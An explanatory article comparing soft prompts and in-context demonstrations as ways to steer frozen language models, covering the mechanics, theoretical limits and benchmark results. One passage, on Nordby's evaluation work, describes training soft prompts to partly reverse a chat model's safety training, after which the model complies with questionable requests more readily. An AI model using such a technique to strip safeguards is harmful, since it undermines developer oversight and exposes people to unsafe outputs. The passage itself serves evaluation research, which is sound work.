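# Soft prompts and in-context demonstrations: two ways to steer a frozen language model, and how each can be checked

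## What are soft prompts and demonstrations, and how does each steer a frozen model?

Soft prompts and in-context demonstrations are two ways to adapt a trained language model to a task without changing the model. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its output depends on its input and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning, the older method of adaptation, changes the weights and produces a separate copy of the model for each task. Demonstrations and soft prompts change only the input. A demonstration is a worked example, an input with its correct output, written into the prompt in ordinary words. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) placed before the input. A training procedure adjusts these vectors until the model does the task well.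 Because a soft prompt is made of numbers, it can't be read the way a demonstration can, and finding out what it makes a model do takes further work.

Both methods steer a model in the everyday sense of the word. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reserve "steering" for a separate family of methods that add vectors to a model's internal activations while it runs.

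### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for Llama 3, a family of models with openly published weights, has about 128,000 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token has a number that identifies its row in a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers in the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights.

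After the look-up, the model works only with vectors, one for each position in the text. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for a program that runs language models, points out that the arithmetic doesn't require these vectors to come from the table, and soft prompts depend on this.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion model. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It then compares each query with the keys and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well query and key match (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Down to Scale Up*). In models of the GPT and Llama type, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last position's final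 vector. The start of a prompt can therefore change the answer at the end, and demonstrations and soft prompts both steer the model this way.

Freezing a model means holding every weight fixed, including the embedding table and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. In the formulas below, φ stands for the frozen weights, and p(y | z; φ) is the probability the model assigns to output y after input z.

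### A prompt made of demonstrations

Take the task of sorting news items into four topics: World, Sports, Business and Science. A prompt with three demonstrations could look like this:

```
Item: Late goal sends Ghana into the final
Topic: Sports

Item: Central bank holds interest rates for a third month
Topic: Business

Item: Telescope finds water vapour around a distant planet
Topic: Science

Item: Airline cuts its profit forecast as fuel costs rise
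Topic:
```

The most likely continuation is a topic, though it may not be the right one. To rule out answers outside the four topics, a program can compare the probabilities of the four topic words and choose the highest. The word "World" does not appear in this prompt, so a careful user would add a fourth demonstration or an opening line that lists all four topics.

With k demonstrations, the input has the form

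[x₁; y₁; …; xₖ; yₖ; x]

where each x with a number is an example item, each y its label, the last x is the new item, and the semicolons join the pieces end to end. The prediction is the y that makes p(y | [x₁; y₁; …; xₖ; yₖ; x]; φ) largest. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, use this notation. No training takes place, and when the user deletes the examples the model is back where it began.

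Researchers call this in-context learning. It became well known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The paper distinguished zero-shot prompts, which hold an instruction and no demonstrations, from one-shot prompts with a single demonstration and few-shot prompts with several. Its few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Windows have since grown much larger. The settings for Llama-3.1-8B in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) allow for 131,072 positions. Brown and colleagues used the word "learning" without taking a position on whether the model works out a new task from the demonstrations or recognises a pattern from its training data.

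The three examples can change from item to item. In *How Does In-Context Learning Help Prompt Tuning?*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a language model to turn every labelled input into a vector. For each new input, they added the example with the nearest vector to the prompt. In the news task, the prompt for the airline item might include an older item about company earnings. Examples chosen this way are called retrieved demonstrations.

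### A prompt made of trained vectors

A written prompt can hold only as many labelled examples as fit in the context window, and improving its wording requires a slow search through combinations of discrete tokens. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) and *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) pointed out these limits and proposed training the prompt instead. Prompt tuning, the method in the second paper, is the simpler of the two.

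Prompt tuning puts m trained vectors in front of the item, each as long as one of the model's own embeddings. Li, Su and Collier (2025), in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, write the input as

[P; E(x)]

Here E(x) is the stack of embeddings that the table gives for the text x, and P is the soft prompt, an m × d matrix, where d is the length of an embedding. Each row of P is a virtual token. For the news task with m = 20, the first layer receives 20 rows of trained numbers followed by the embeddings of the airline item. Training P uses labelled items, which can number in the thousands, but the prompt itself contains no examples.

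Training looks for the P that minimises the loss

L(P) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | [P; E(xᵢ)]; φ)

where the sum runs over the labelled items. Each term is zero if the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The weights φ appear in the formula, but the minimisation may change only P. When the output is longer than one token, the log-probabilities of its tokens add up. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, who train soft prompts on long solutions to mathematics and programming problems, divide that sum by the length of the answer.

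P needs starting values. Lester and colleagues compared random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the label words. The label words worked best in small models, but the choice made no difference in the largest model, which had 11 billion parameters. For the news task, the label-word method would set four virtual tokens to the embeddings of World, Sports, Business and Science, and the other sixteen to embeddings of common tokens.

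One training step then goes as follows. The program takes a labelled item, say a report of a bank merger with the label Business, puts the current P before its embeddings and runs the frozen model. If the model gives "Business" a probability of 0.40, the loss is −ln 0.40, about 0.92. The program next works backwards from the loss through all 32 layers to the input and arrives at the gradient, which records for every number in P how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Finally it moves each number a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

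P ← P − η ∇L(P)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the same item were run again immediately afterwards, the probability of "Business" might be 0.43 and the loss 0.84. The update leaves every weight in φ unchanged. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 such steps, each on 32 examples, with an optimiser that refines this rule. After training, the user saves P and discards the gradients.

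Freezing the model does not avoid the backward pass, which takes the most compute, but it does save memory. Adam, a common optimiser, stores a gradient and two running averages for every number it trains, as Lialin and colleagues explain, and a soft prompt has very few numbers to train. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, compares soft prompts with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices inside the layers. Each training step can adjust something at every depth with LoRA, but only the input with a soft prompt, at the far end of the backward pass. The paper therefore rates soft prompts as the weaker option for optimisation.

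A soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trained numbers, which take up 164 kilobytes at two bytes each. The model has about 8 billion numbers, nearly 100,000 times as many. Soft prompts vary widely in length. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* uses between one and three vectors, Lester and colleagues used 100 by default, and Zhang and colleagues use 256. The vectors usually go at the front of the input, but the Carnegie Mellon and Apple experiments, on a model that takes both images and text, got their best results with the vectors between the image and the words.

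### Prefix tuning and hybrids

Li and Liang's earlier method, prefix tuning, trains vectors for the attention step of every layer. Each layer computes keys and values from the text as usual, and prefix tuning puts m trained keys and m trained values in front of them. The news item's tokens then attend to these as if they came from earlier text, which is where the term "virtual tokens" comes from. The loss is the same as above, with all the trained keys and values in place of P.

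In Llama-3.1-8B, a key or a value has 1,024 numbers at each position in each layer (8 heads of 128 numbers). A prefix of 20 positions across the model's 32 layers therefore has 20 × 32 × 2 × 1,024 = 1,310,720 trained numbers, sixteen times as many as a soft prompt of the same length.

Soft prompts and prefix tuning are more alike than their parameter counts suggest. In a model that attends only to earlier tokens, a soft prompt at the very front also produces keys and values in each layer, and these are the same for every news item because nothing comes before the prompt. But the frozen layers compute all 1.3 million of these numbers from the 81,920 adjustable numbers in P, while prefix tuning sets each of the 1.3 million directly. Li and Liang therefore considered training only the input less expressive. The extra freedom of prefix tuning made training unstable, so they generated the prefix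 from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training.

Soft prompts and demonstrations can also share one input. The hybrid form is

[P; E(x₁; y₁; …; xₖ; yₖ; x)]

with the trained vectors first, then the demonstrations, then the new item. Sun and colleagues credit the idea to Singhal and colleagues, who in 2022 used it under the name "instruction prompt tuning" to adapt a model to medicine. Sun and colleagues trained P with a retrieved demonstration already in place, so the vectors adapted to having an example beside them. On all five of their tasks that one demonstration more than doubled the average length of the input.

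Lu and colleagues combine the methods differently, using the demonstrations to supply the starting values. One version begins with the embeddings of the demonstrations as its soft prompt. The other runs the demonstrations through the model once and keeps the keys and values of every layer as a prefix. Gradient descent then refines the soft prompt or the prefix. Because the prompt now contains the answers to its own training examples, the program hides the vectors that came from a demonstration whenever it trains on that demonstration, so that the model cannot simply copy the label.

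### Access, and where soft prompts are in use

Demonstrations need only a way to send text to a model and get text back, so they work with a closed model, whose maker keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, as well as with one on the user's own machine.

Soft prompts need access that a text interface does not give. Training one requires gradients, so the user needs a copy of the model that they can backpropagate through. *RASPRef* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt improvement, gives this as the reason such methods do not work on closed models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no closed model is known to give outsiders access to its internal states, whereas open-weight models give full access. A company can train soft prompts for its own closed model, but its customers cannot.

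The second requirement is a server that accepts vectors where it would normally take text. Gradients are no longer needed once the prompt is in use. vLLM accepts vectors if the operator enables the feature, but its documentation advises doing so only for trusted users, because an array of the wrong shape can crash the program. NVIDIA, whose server software has a similar option, requires the vectors to come from exactly the model that the server is running. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes how to avoid the special input by adding the trained vectors to the embedding table as new rows, leaving the existing rows unchanged. Each new row gets its own token, and the result can be served like any other model. This too requires the model's files.

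Published work from 2026 fits this pattern, as all the models used have open weights. Zhang and colleagues trained soft prompts on models of 7 to 35 billion parameters for mathematics, programming and multi-step agent tasks. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple group used Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in aerial, industrial and medical images, and Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 and several Llama 3 models. It is much harder to say how many commercial products rely on soft prompts, since research papers and software manuals don't count them, but the tools are at least readily available. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, the manual of a software library for adapting models, covers both prompt tuning and prefix tuning. It recommends starting with a few examples in the prompt and, if the model can do the task, training a soft prompt that takes up fewer tokens.

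## What can a prompt make a frozen model do, and what can it not?

Prefix tuning is the most general of the methods described so far. A text prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors all come from the embedding table, and a prefix can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt by storing the keys and values that the frozen layers would have computed from it. Any limit on what a prefix can do therefore also applies to demonstrations and soft prompts.

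Soft prompts can use vectors outside the embedding table, which widens the range of outputs. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model, each of its 32,000 tokens in turn as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single virtual token instead, a non-exhaustive search found 46,812 different completions of ten tokens. They also designed a transformer in which one virtual token can produce any output sequence, but its weights just read the sequence out of the vector. Models trained on text don't work this way, and Petrov, Torr and Bibi derive a limit for them in the same paper.

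### One layer of attention

In an attention step, position i gives position j a score, sᵢⱼ, which comes from i's query and j's key. The weight on j is then

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

where the sum runs over all the positions that i can attend to. Now put one trained vector in front, at position 0. It brings its own key and value, so the denominator gains a term, exp(sᵢ₀). The numerators for the item's positions stay as they were, because the prefix changes neither their keys nor the query at i. If αᵢ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, the new weight on each position of the item is

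A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

Any prefix shrinks all the weights on the original words by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. In the airline headline, suppose "forecast" attends to only three words, and the exponentials of its scores are 1 for "Airline", 4 for "cuts" and 3 for "profit". The weights are 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375. A prefix vector whose exponential is 8 gets half of the attention, so the three weights fall to 0.0625, 0.25 and 0.1875. "Cuts" still gets four times the weight of "Airline".

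The output at position i is the weighted average of the values. Call it tᵢ when there is no prefix, and write v₀ for the prefix's value. With the prefix, the output becomes

t′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ + αᵢ v₀

The prefix pulls the output towards a vector, v₀, that is the same for every news item. The item affects only the strength of the pull. A prefix of m vectors offers up to m such directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that the division of attention among the positions in trained prefixes hardly changed from one input to the next, so the prefixes did not use their full range. Fine-tuning does not have this limit, because it can change the matrices that produce queries and keys, and therefore the attention scores.

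In a deeper model the limit loosens, since the first layer's altered outputs are the second layer's inputs. Ignore everything that lies between the two attention steps, and let H be the matrix that turns a pair of inputs into a score in the second layer. The score that position i gives position j is now

t′ᵢᵀHt′ⱼ = αᵢαⱼ v₀ᵀHv₀ + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) tᵢᵀHv₀ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) v₀ᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The two middle terms are new and depend on the item, so here the prefix does change relative attention. But apart from the scaling factors, each depends on only one position. For example, the prefix could make the second layer attend more to every number in a news item, but it could not add a new rule about which word should attend to which other word, which fine-tuning can do by changing H.

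### Drawing out skills and teaching new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers trained from scratch. A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order, with 91% of sequences correct. Fine-tuning all its weights for descending order gave 85%, while a one-vector prefix gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Descending order requires attending to the largest first, and a prefix can't make that change.

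Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. Another one-layer model learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two), but its input didn't indicate which to perform. It performed each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. The model's heads had learned the attention patterns for all four tasks, and the constant bias from the prefix was enough to select one. Similarly, a language model given "I didn't enjoy the movie" could continue the review, label its sentiment or translate it into French.

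A prefix can also combine skills. With ten trained vectors, a 40-layer model that could already do the same four tasks sorted the digits and then added one to each with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on double histogram, a task that replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3 1 3 5 becomes 2 1 2 1. A lack of trainable parameters does not explain this failure. In a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92% on the task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters got 0%.

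From these results, Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can draw out and combine what a model learned in pretraining, but cannot teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. They acknowledge that the evidence for this limit is weaker for large models than for small ones. A prompt has little to combine in a model with four skills, but a large language model has far more, perhaps including general procedures for learning from examples. Even small transformers can fit a linear model to demonstrations in their prompt. Much of what a trained soft prompt seems to teach a model may be existing behavior that the prompt draws out, such as answering in a set format.

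The derivation also assumes that the prompt comes before the input. Virtual tokens placed after part of the input, such as those after the image in the Carnegie Mellon and Apple experiments, take in information from that part in the deeper layers. Whether this makes them more powerful is an open question.

### Deep models and competition for attention

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept the analysis for shallow transformers but reject it as the reason prefix tuning does poorly on modern language models. They trained a prefix for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and ran the model on one comment from a set of emotion-labelled posts and one customer's question to a bank. They then took the last layer's attention weights, removed the share that went to the prefix and rescaled the rest. If the one-layer result carried over to the whole model, the rescaled weights would match those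 of the model without a prefix, but they differed considerably.

A second measurement compared the internal representations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, at its 18th layer, with and without adaptation. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, LoRA scored 0.9978, while a prefix scored 0.8802 with 16 vectors, 0.8242 with 32 and 0.7957 with 64. These scores are a weak stand-in for changes in attention, because the pull towards v₀ changes representations even where relative attention stays fixed. Wang, Chen and colleagues treat them as a close one. The attention maps are better evidence, though they cover two inputs and one layer. They also fit the second-layer formula above, which allows relative attention to change. The two papers therefore disagree about how much the remaining restriction matters in a model with dozens of layers, which neither paper measures.

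The alternative explanation starts from the same equation, t′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ + αᵢ v₀. The prefix and the input share a fixed amount of attention, so more for one means less for the other. If all scores are equal, a 32-vector prefix in front of a 32-token input takes half of the attention, and the model loses much of the detail in the input. In front of a 3,200-token input, the same prefix takes about 1% and has almost no influence. Long inputs and long chains of reasoning are now common, which would make the problem worse.

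Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore designed a method in which the prefix doesn't compete with the input for attention. The method leaves the attention weights unchanged and adds a separate term, φ(qᵢ)ᵀM, to the output, where qᵢ is the query, φ is a fixed function and M is a trained matrix. They trained each method on a single example per class. On the 28 emotion labels, LLaMA2-7B-Chat reached 5.6% with an ordinary prefix, 36.2% with LoRA and 45.2% with the new method. On sorting encyclopedia abstracts into 14 classes, it reached 61.3%, 90.1% and 92.7%. The three methods ranked in the same order on both tasks with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

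The new method works better, but it is unclear why, because it makes two changes at once. It ends the competition for attention and also replaces a short list of vectors with a more expressive matrix. If the old method's problem was limited expressiveness, the second change alone should improve results.

### Prompts as evidence about a coin

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive a limit on prompting without examining the network's internals. Suppose a model trains on sequences from many sources without being told which source produced each one. The best strategy is Bayesian prediction, which means inferring from the sequence so far how probable each source is, then averaging the sources' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. A large enough network that trains long enough will approximate this strategy,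 and a prompt then acts as evidence about the source.

Their example is a coin. Each training sequence comes from a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After n flips with h heads, the plausibility of a bias θ is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. Averaging θ over that curve gives the best prediction for the next flip:

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

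Before any flips the prediction is 1/2, and after three heads in a row it is 4/5.

Demonstrations can turn this predictor into a specialist for one coin. For a coin with bias 0.2, a prompt with 1 head in 8 flips leads it to predict the correct probability of heads, 2/10, but one more head raises the prediction to 3/11, or 0.27. With 199 heads in 998 flips, it predicts 200/1,000, and one more head raises that only to 0.201. As the prompt grows, the curve of plausible biases narrows to a spike at 0.2. The same holds for any single task that the pretraining data covered, provided the prompt can be long enough.

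Now suppose the target is a mixture, where someone picks a coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, each with probability 1/2, and flips it repeatedly. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5, moves to 0.68 after one head and settles at 0.8 if the heads continue. It has to give weight to both biases and shift quickly to one of them. No series of flips puts the pretrained predictor in that state, because its curve over possible biases starts flat and can have only one peak after any flips, while the mixture needs two. With no prompt, it reaches 11/12, or 0.92, after ten heads. With a balanced prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails, it starts correctly at 0.5 but reaches only 61/112, or 0.54, after the same ten heads, because the prompt has concentrated the curve around 0.5.

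Genewein and colleagues checked this on a transformer with one attention layer and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 flips, then searched for the six-position prompt that worked best on sequences of 50. They tried every possible series of six flips as a text prompt. For the single coin, the best series fell short of the ideal predictor, but a soft prompt of six vectors matched it and fell only slightly short on sequences of 200 flips. Six flips carry little information, while each vector in the soft prompt had 128 adjustable numbers and could put the network into states that no real flips produce.

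On the two-coin mixture, the soft prompt improved on the unprompted model but did not reach the ideal, and lengthening it from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help. Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the transformer both succeeded. The Bayesian argument covers only prompts made of real flips, so it does not establish that soft prompts have the same limit. The evidence that they did in this case is experimental and comes from very small networks.

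Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights. The prompted network came close to the ideal predictor both for coins of random bias and for the two-coin mixture, though its predictions deteriorated rapidly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. Soft prompts had almost no effect on an untrained LSTM. A soft prompt can thus build some behaviour from the computations an untrained transformer already performs, at least over short sequences, as well as draw out what a model learned in pretraining.

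The two-coin barrier has exceptions. If pretraining had used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both possibilities open. A universal predictor, which weighs every computable source, could in principle be prompted toward any computable target, but the prompt might have to be extremely long. Language models learn from a vast and largely unknown mixture of sources, so it is hard to tell which two-peaked targets no prompt can create, or which tasks are truly new to them. For new tasks, Genewein and colleagues cite Petrov and colleagues in support. They quote a softer version of that paper's conclusion, published in 2024, that prompts "may not be able to" learn tasks that need new attention patterns. This wording fits the evidence better than "cannot".

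### How many examples a prompt can fix

Researchers have also studied how many arbitrary input-output pairs a prompt can make a frozen model reproduce. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) first show that, for any chosen accuracy, there is a transformer that prompts alone can steer to approximate every function whose output never changes more than L times as fast as its input. However, this transformer is purpose-built, and such constructions are impractically large. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) report that a related construction would need a prompt of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ neurons to store two pairs of length two.

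Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove that, for a given one-layer transformer, there are two examples such that no prompt of any length can make the model fit both. The examples end in the same token, x₀, and differ in the token before it. Because the query at x₀ is the same in both, the prompt pulls the output there in the same direction, and only the strength of the pull differs. But the two targets require pulls in incompatible directions. The proof assumes that the query, key and value matrices have full rank, meaning that they discard no information. It also restricts the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately after attention. In a numerical test with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prompt stopped reducing the error beyond a certain point, while tuning the feed-forward network removed the error almost entirely.

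Meyer and colleagues object that full rank is a strong assumption. For example, in BERT-base, a widely used model from 2018, each head's value matrix has rank 64 in a space of 768 dimensions. They prove a similar result, also limited to one layer, that allows several heads and requires only a mild condition on the feed-forward weights and enough dimensions for the number of heads.

Another theorem in the 2023 paper shows that for any one-layer transformer, some sets of n examples, with n smaller than the embedding length d, take at least n virtual tokens to memorise. Those n tokens contain n × d trained numbers. LoRA can memorise n examples with on the order of n × d parameters, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that LoRA needs fewer, although a prompt may need more than n tokens.

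For deeper models, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues show that if no attention step or feed-forward network enlarges the difference between two inputs, then different inputs always give different outputs, so no prompt can fit data in which two inputs share one output. The theorem concerns exact output vectors, so it doesn't rule out classification. Two news items can have different output vectors and still have the same most likely word, such as the label Business. The condition also fails once the prompt's vectors are large enough, and in LLaMA-7B the size of a soft prompt kept growing during training until the loss levelled off.

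Meyer and colleagues drop the restriction to one layer and count. Their inputs and targets have vectors of length at most r, and an output is correct if it lies within a distance ε of its target, with r more than three times ε. They also assume that the transformer never magnifies a difference between inputs by more than a factor L. A prompt of m_p vectors then has a limited number of settings that lead to noticeably different outputs. The number of possible targets for k pairs, each m tokens long, grows exponentially with m × k. Once k exceeds roughly

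(m_p / m) × log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

the share of target sets that any prompt can reach shrinks exponentially. The number of arbitrary pairs therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt, whether it consists of demonstrations or trained vectors. With r = 30, ε = 1 and L = 1,000,000, values chosen only for illustration, the fraction with the logarithms is about 8. Twenty virtual tokens could then fix about 16 pairs of ten tokens each.

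The same paper also proves that there is a cap no prompt length can overcome, and offers this as an explanation for the trouble real models have with long contexts. But the formula for the cap contains the factor (2Lr)ᵈ. With L = 1, r = 30 and BERT-base's 768 dimensions, that factor exceeds 10¹³⁰⁰, so no practical prompt would come near the cap. The proportional bound is more useful, but it applies to pairs with no pattern. When a task follows a rule, the prompt doesn't have to store each answer separately.

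### How many virtual tokens a behaviour takes

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, turns prompt length into a measuring instrument. The conditional distance of a behaviour is the smallest number of virtual tokens that brings the loss on it down to a chosen threshold:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Here M is the model, D the data for the task, T the threshold, and L(M, D, n) the loss after training a soft prompt of n virtual tokens. When there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point where adding tokens stops helping. Soft prompts suit this purpose because they don't change the model's internal workings, whereas LoRA might add an ability the model lacked.

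Most of the measurements use small models from the Pythia family. The table gives the loss for the one with 160 million parameters. Losses are comparable only within a row, because the tasks differ between rows.

| Task | No soft prompt | 1 virtual token | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | 23.5 | 0.177 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.370 | 0.004 |
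| Predict the token eight places ahead | 22.1 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 9.41 | 8.51 |
| Find a path on a small grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.673 | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Getting the model to repeat one token takes almost no steering, and a longer string takes more. Performance on chess kept improving up to 1,024 virtual tokens, where the loss was 0.91, but even then the model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the prompt was combining fragments of the model's machinery, such as those for formatting moves, and that the model had no real chess skill to draw out. In the path-finding and chess tasks, a small trained network generated the virtual tokens from extra information, such as the players' ratings, so these prompts were somewhat richer than ordinary ones.

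In the best-known use of the method, Nordby trained soft prompts to push the chat version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, back towards plain prediction of web text, as a stand-in for undoing safety training. The loss on web text fell from 2.3342 without a soft prompt to 2.2958 with 16 virtual tokens and 2.2935 with 64. The original model, before chat training, had a loss of 2.3097 without a prompt, so at first sight the soft prompt more than reversed the chat training.

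But the same procedure also improved the original model, from 2.3097 to 2.2848. That model had no chat training to undo, so its gain of 0.025 must come from adapting to this collection of web text. The chat model gained 0.041, which leaves about 0.016 for the reversal itself. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.0245 to 0.0087, or by about two thirds. In sample outputs, the prompted chat model still tended to produce dialogue, but it complied with questionable requests much more readily. Nordby calls the reversal partially successful.

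A distance measured in virtual tokens depends on how well the prompt was trained. Nordby ran everything on one graphics card and stopped most runs before the loss had levelled off. On the path-finding task, 64 virtual tokens did slightly worse than 16, probably because training was unfinished. A high count can therefore mean either that a behaviour is remote or that the optimiser failed to find a shorter prompt. A low count is firmer evidence that some input can produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model learned it in pretraining, since Genewein and colleagues got nearly ideal coin predictions from a transformer with random weights.

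## Which works better for classification and rating?

Soft prompts have beaten text prompts on classification and rating in several studies, sometimes by a wide margin. A fair test would give both methods the same frozen model, the same labelled examples and the same scoring rule. Each study below fails to match at least one of these, so part of its margin may come from that difference rather than from the method.

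### Tuned T5 against GPT-3

The best-known comparison is in the 2021 paper in which Lester and colleagues introduced prompt tuning. They trained soft prompts for five sizes of Google's T5 model, from 77 million to 11 billion parameters, and tested them on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight English-language tasks, most of them classification. One task is to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, and another is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For text prompts, they used the few-shot scores that Brown and colleagues had published for GPT-3.

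With soft prompts, the largest T5 averaged 90.5 on the benchmark's development items, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 71.8 on the test items. The two sets of items differ, but the gap was also large when Lester and colleagues plotted development scores for both models. T5-Large, with 783 million parameters, beat the full GPT-3, which is more than 220 times its size. The smallest T5 matched a version of GPT-3 more than 16 times larger.

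The two methods were given very different amounts of data. Brown and colleagues put 32 randomly chosen examples of a task into the prompt. Lester and colleagues trained on each task's full training set, from 250 examples for the smallest task to 100,730 for the largest. With 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, training could go through the smallest set 3,840 times. Lester and colleagues also kept the version of each soft prompt that did best on the development items, then reported its score on those same items. The smallest task has only 56 development items, so one answer changes the score by almost two points.

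The models also differed. GPT-3 was a closed model, so outsiders could not train a soft prompt for it. Lester and colleagues instead gave GPT-3's text prompts to their T5 models, which scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. They suggest that T5's different training data, different architecture and shorter inputs may explain this. A comparison within T5 would have favoured soft prompts even more, but perhaps only because T5 uses demonstrations poorly. These results don't show how much of the nearly 19-point gap is due to the method.

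T5 also needed preparation. Google had trained it to fill in gaps marked by special symbols, so it had never had to continue ordinary text. Before freezing each model, Lester and colleagues trained it to do so for up to 100,000 more steps. Without this training, the middle-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never learned to produce a permitted label, and instead copied pieces of the input or returned nothing. These zeros don't show that the models misunderstood the passages.

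Lester and colleagues found that the gap between soft prompts and fine-tuning narrowed as models grew. At 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt matched even a model fine-tuned on all the tasks together. Most model sizes needed more than one virtual token to do well, but the largest did well with just one, which holds only 4,096 numbers. They suggest that a larger model needs a weaker signal to produce a given behaviour. Soft prompts also mostly held up better than fine-tuning on text from unfamiliar domains.

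Demonstrations also work better with larger models. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 got 53.7% right without demonstrations and 65.2% with several. Smaller versions of the model showed no comparable benefit. The T5 results therefore don't establish that soft prompts benefit more from model size than demonstrations do.

### The same benchmark on a Llama model

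The 2021 result may not hold for a newer model. In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts of 100 virtual tokens for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 27 datasets, including seven from SuperGLUE. Every input already included a written instruction, so their test measures what a soft prompt adds to that instruction. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

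| Task | Instruction only | With prompt tuning | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 80.8 | 77.0 | 91.0 |
| CB (whether a text supports a claim) | 47.0 | 41.3 | 83.9 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) | 73.8 | 79.5 | 97.8 |
| MultiRC (judging answers about a passage) | 68.0 | 75.0 | 88.8 |
| ReCoRD (filling in a missing name) | 49.4 | 38.9 | 90.3 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning) | 66.6 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
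| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 43.6 | 5.6 | 53.6 |

The soft prompt lowered the score on five of the seven tasks, while LoRA raised it on all seven. Belanec and colleagues think the training settings are a likely cause. They used one learning rate, 0.00005, for every method and did little tuning. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3, after 40 search runs for prompt tuning alone. The two groups used different optimisers, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a factor of 6,000 is large enough to matter. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how soft prompts perform with default settings than of how well they can perform. A soft prompt trained without a search for good settings may well do worse than the instruction alone.

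### Separating knowledge from format

A model can lose a point for a correct answer in the wrong format. If a benchmark expects "#### Berlin" and the model writes "It is Berlin", an exact-match check marks the answer wrong. This happens most to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short round of prompt tuning to fix this.

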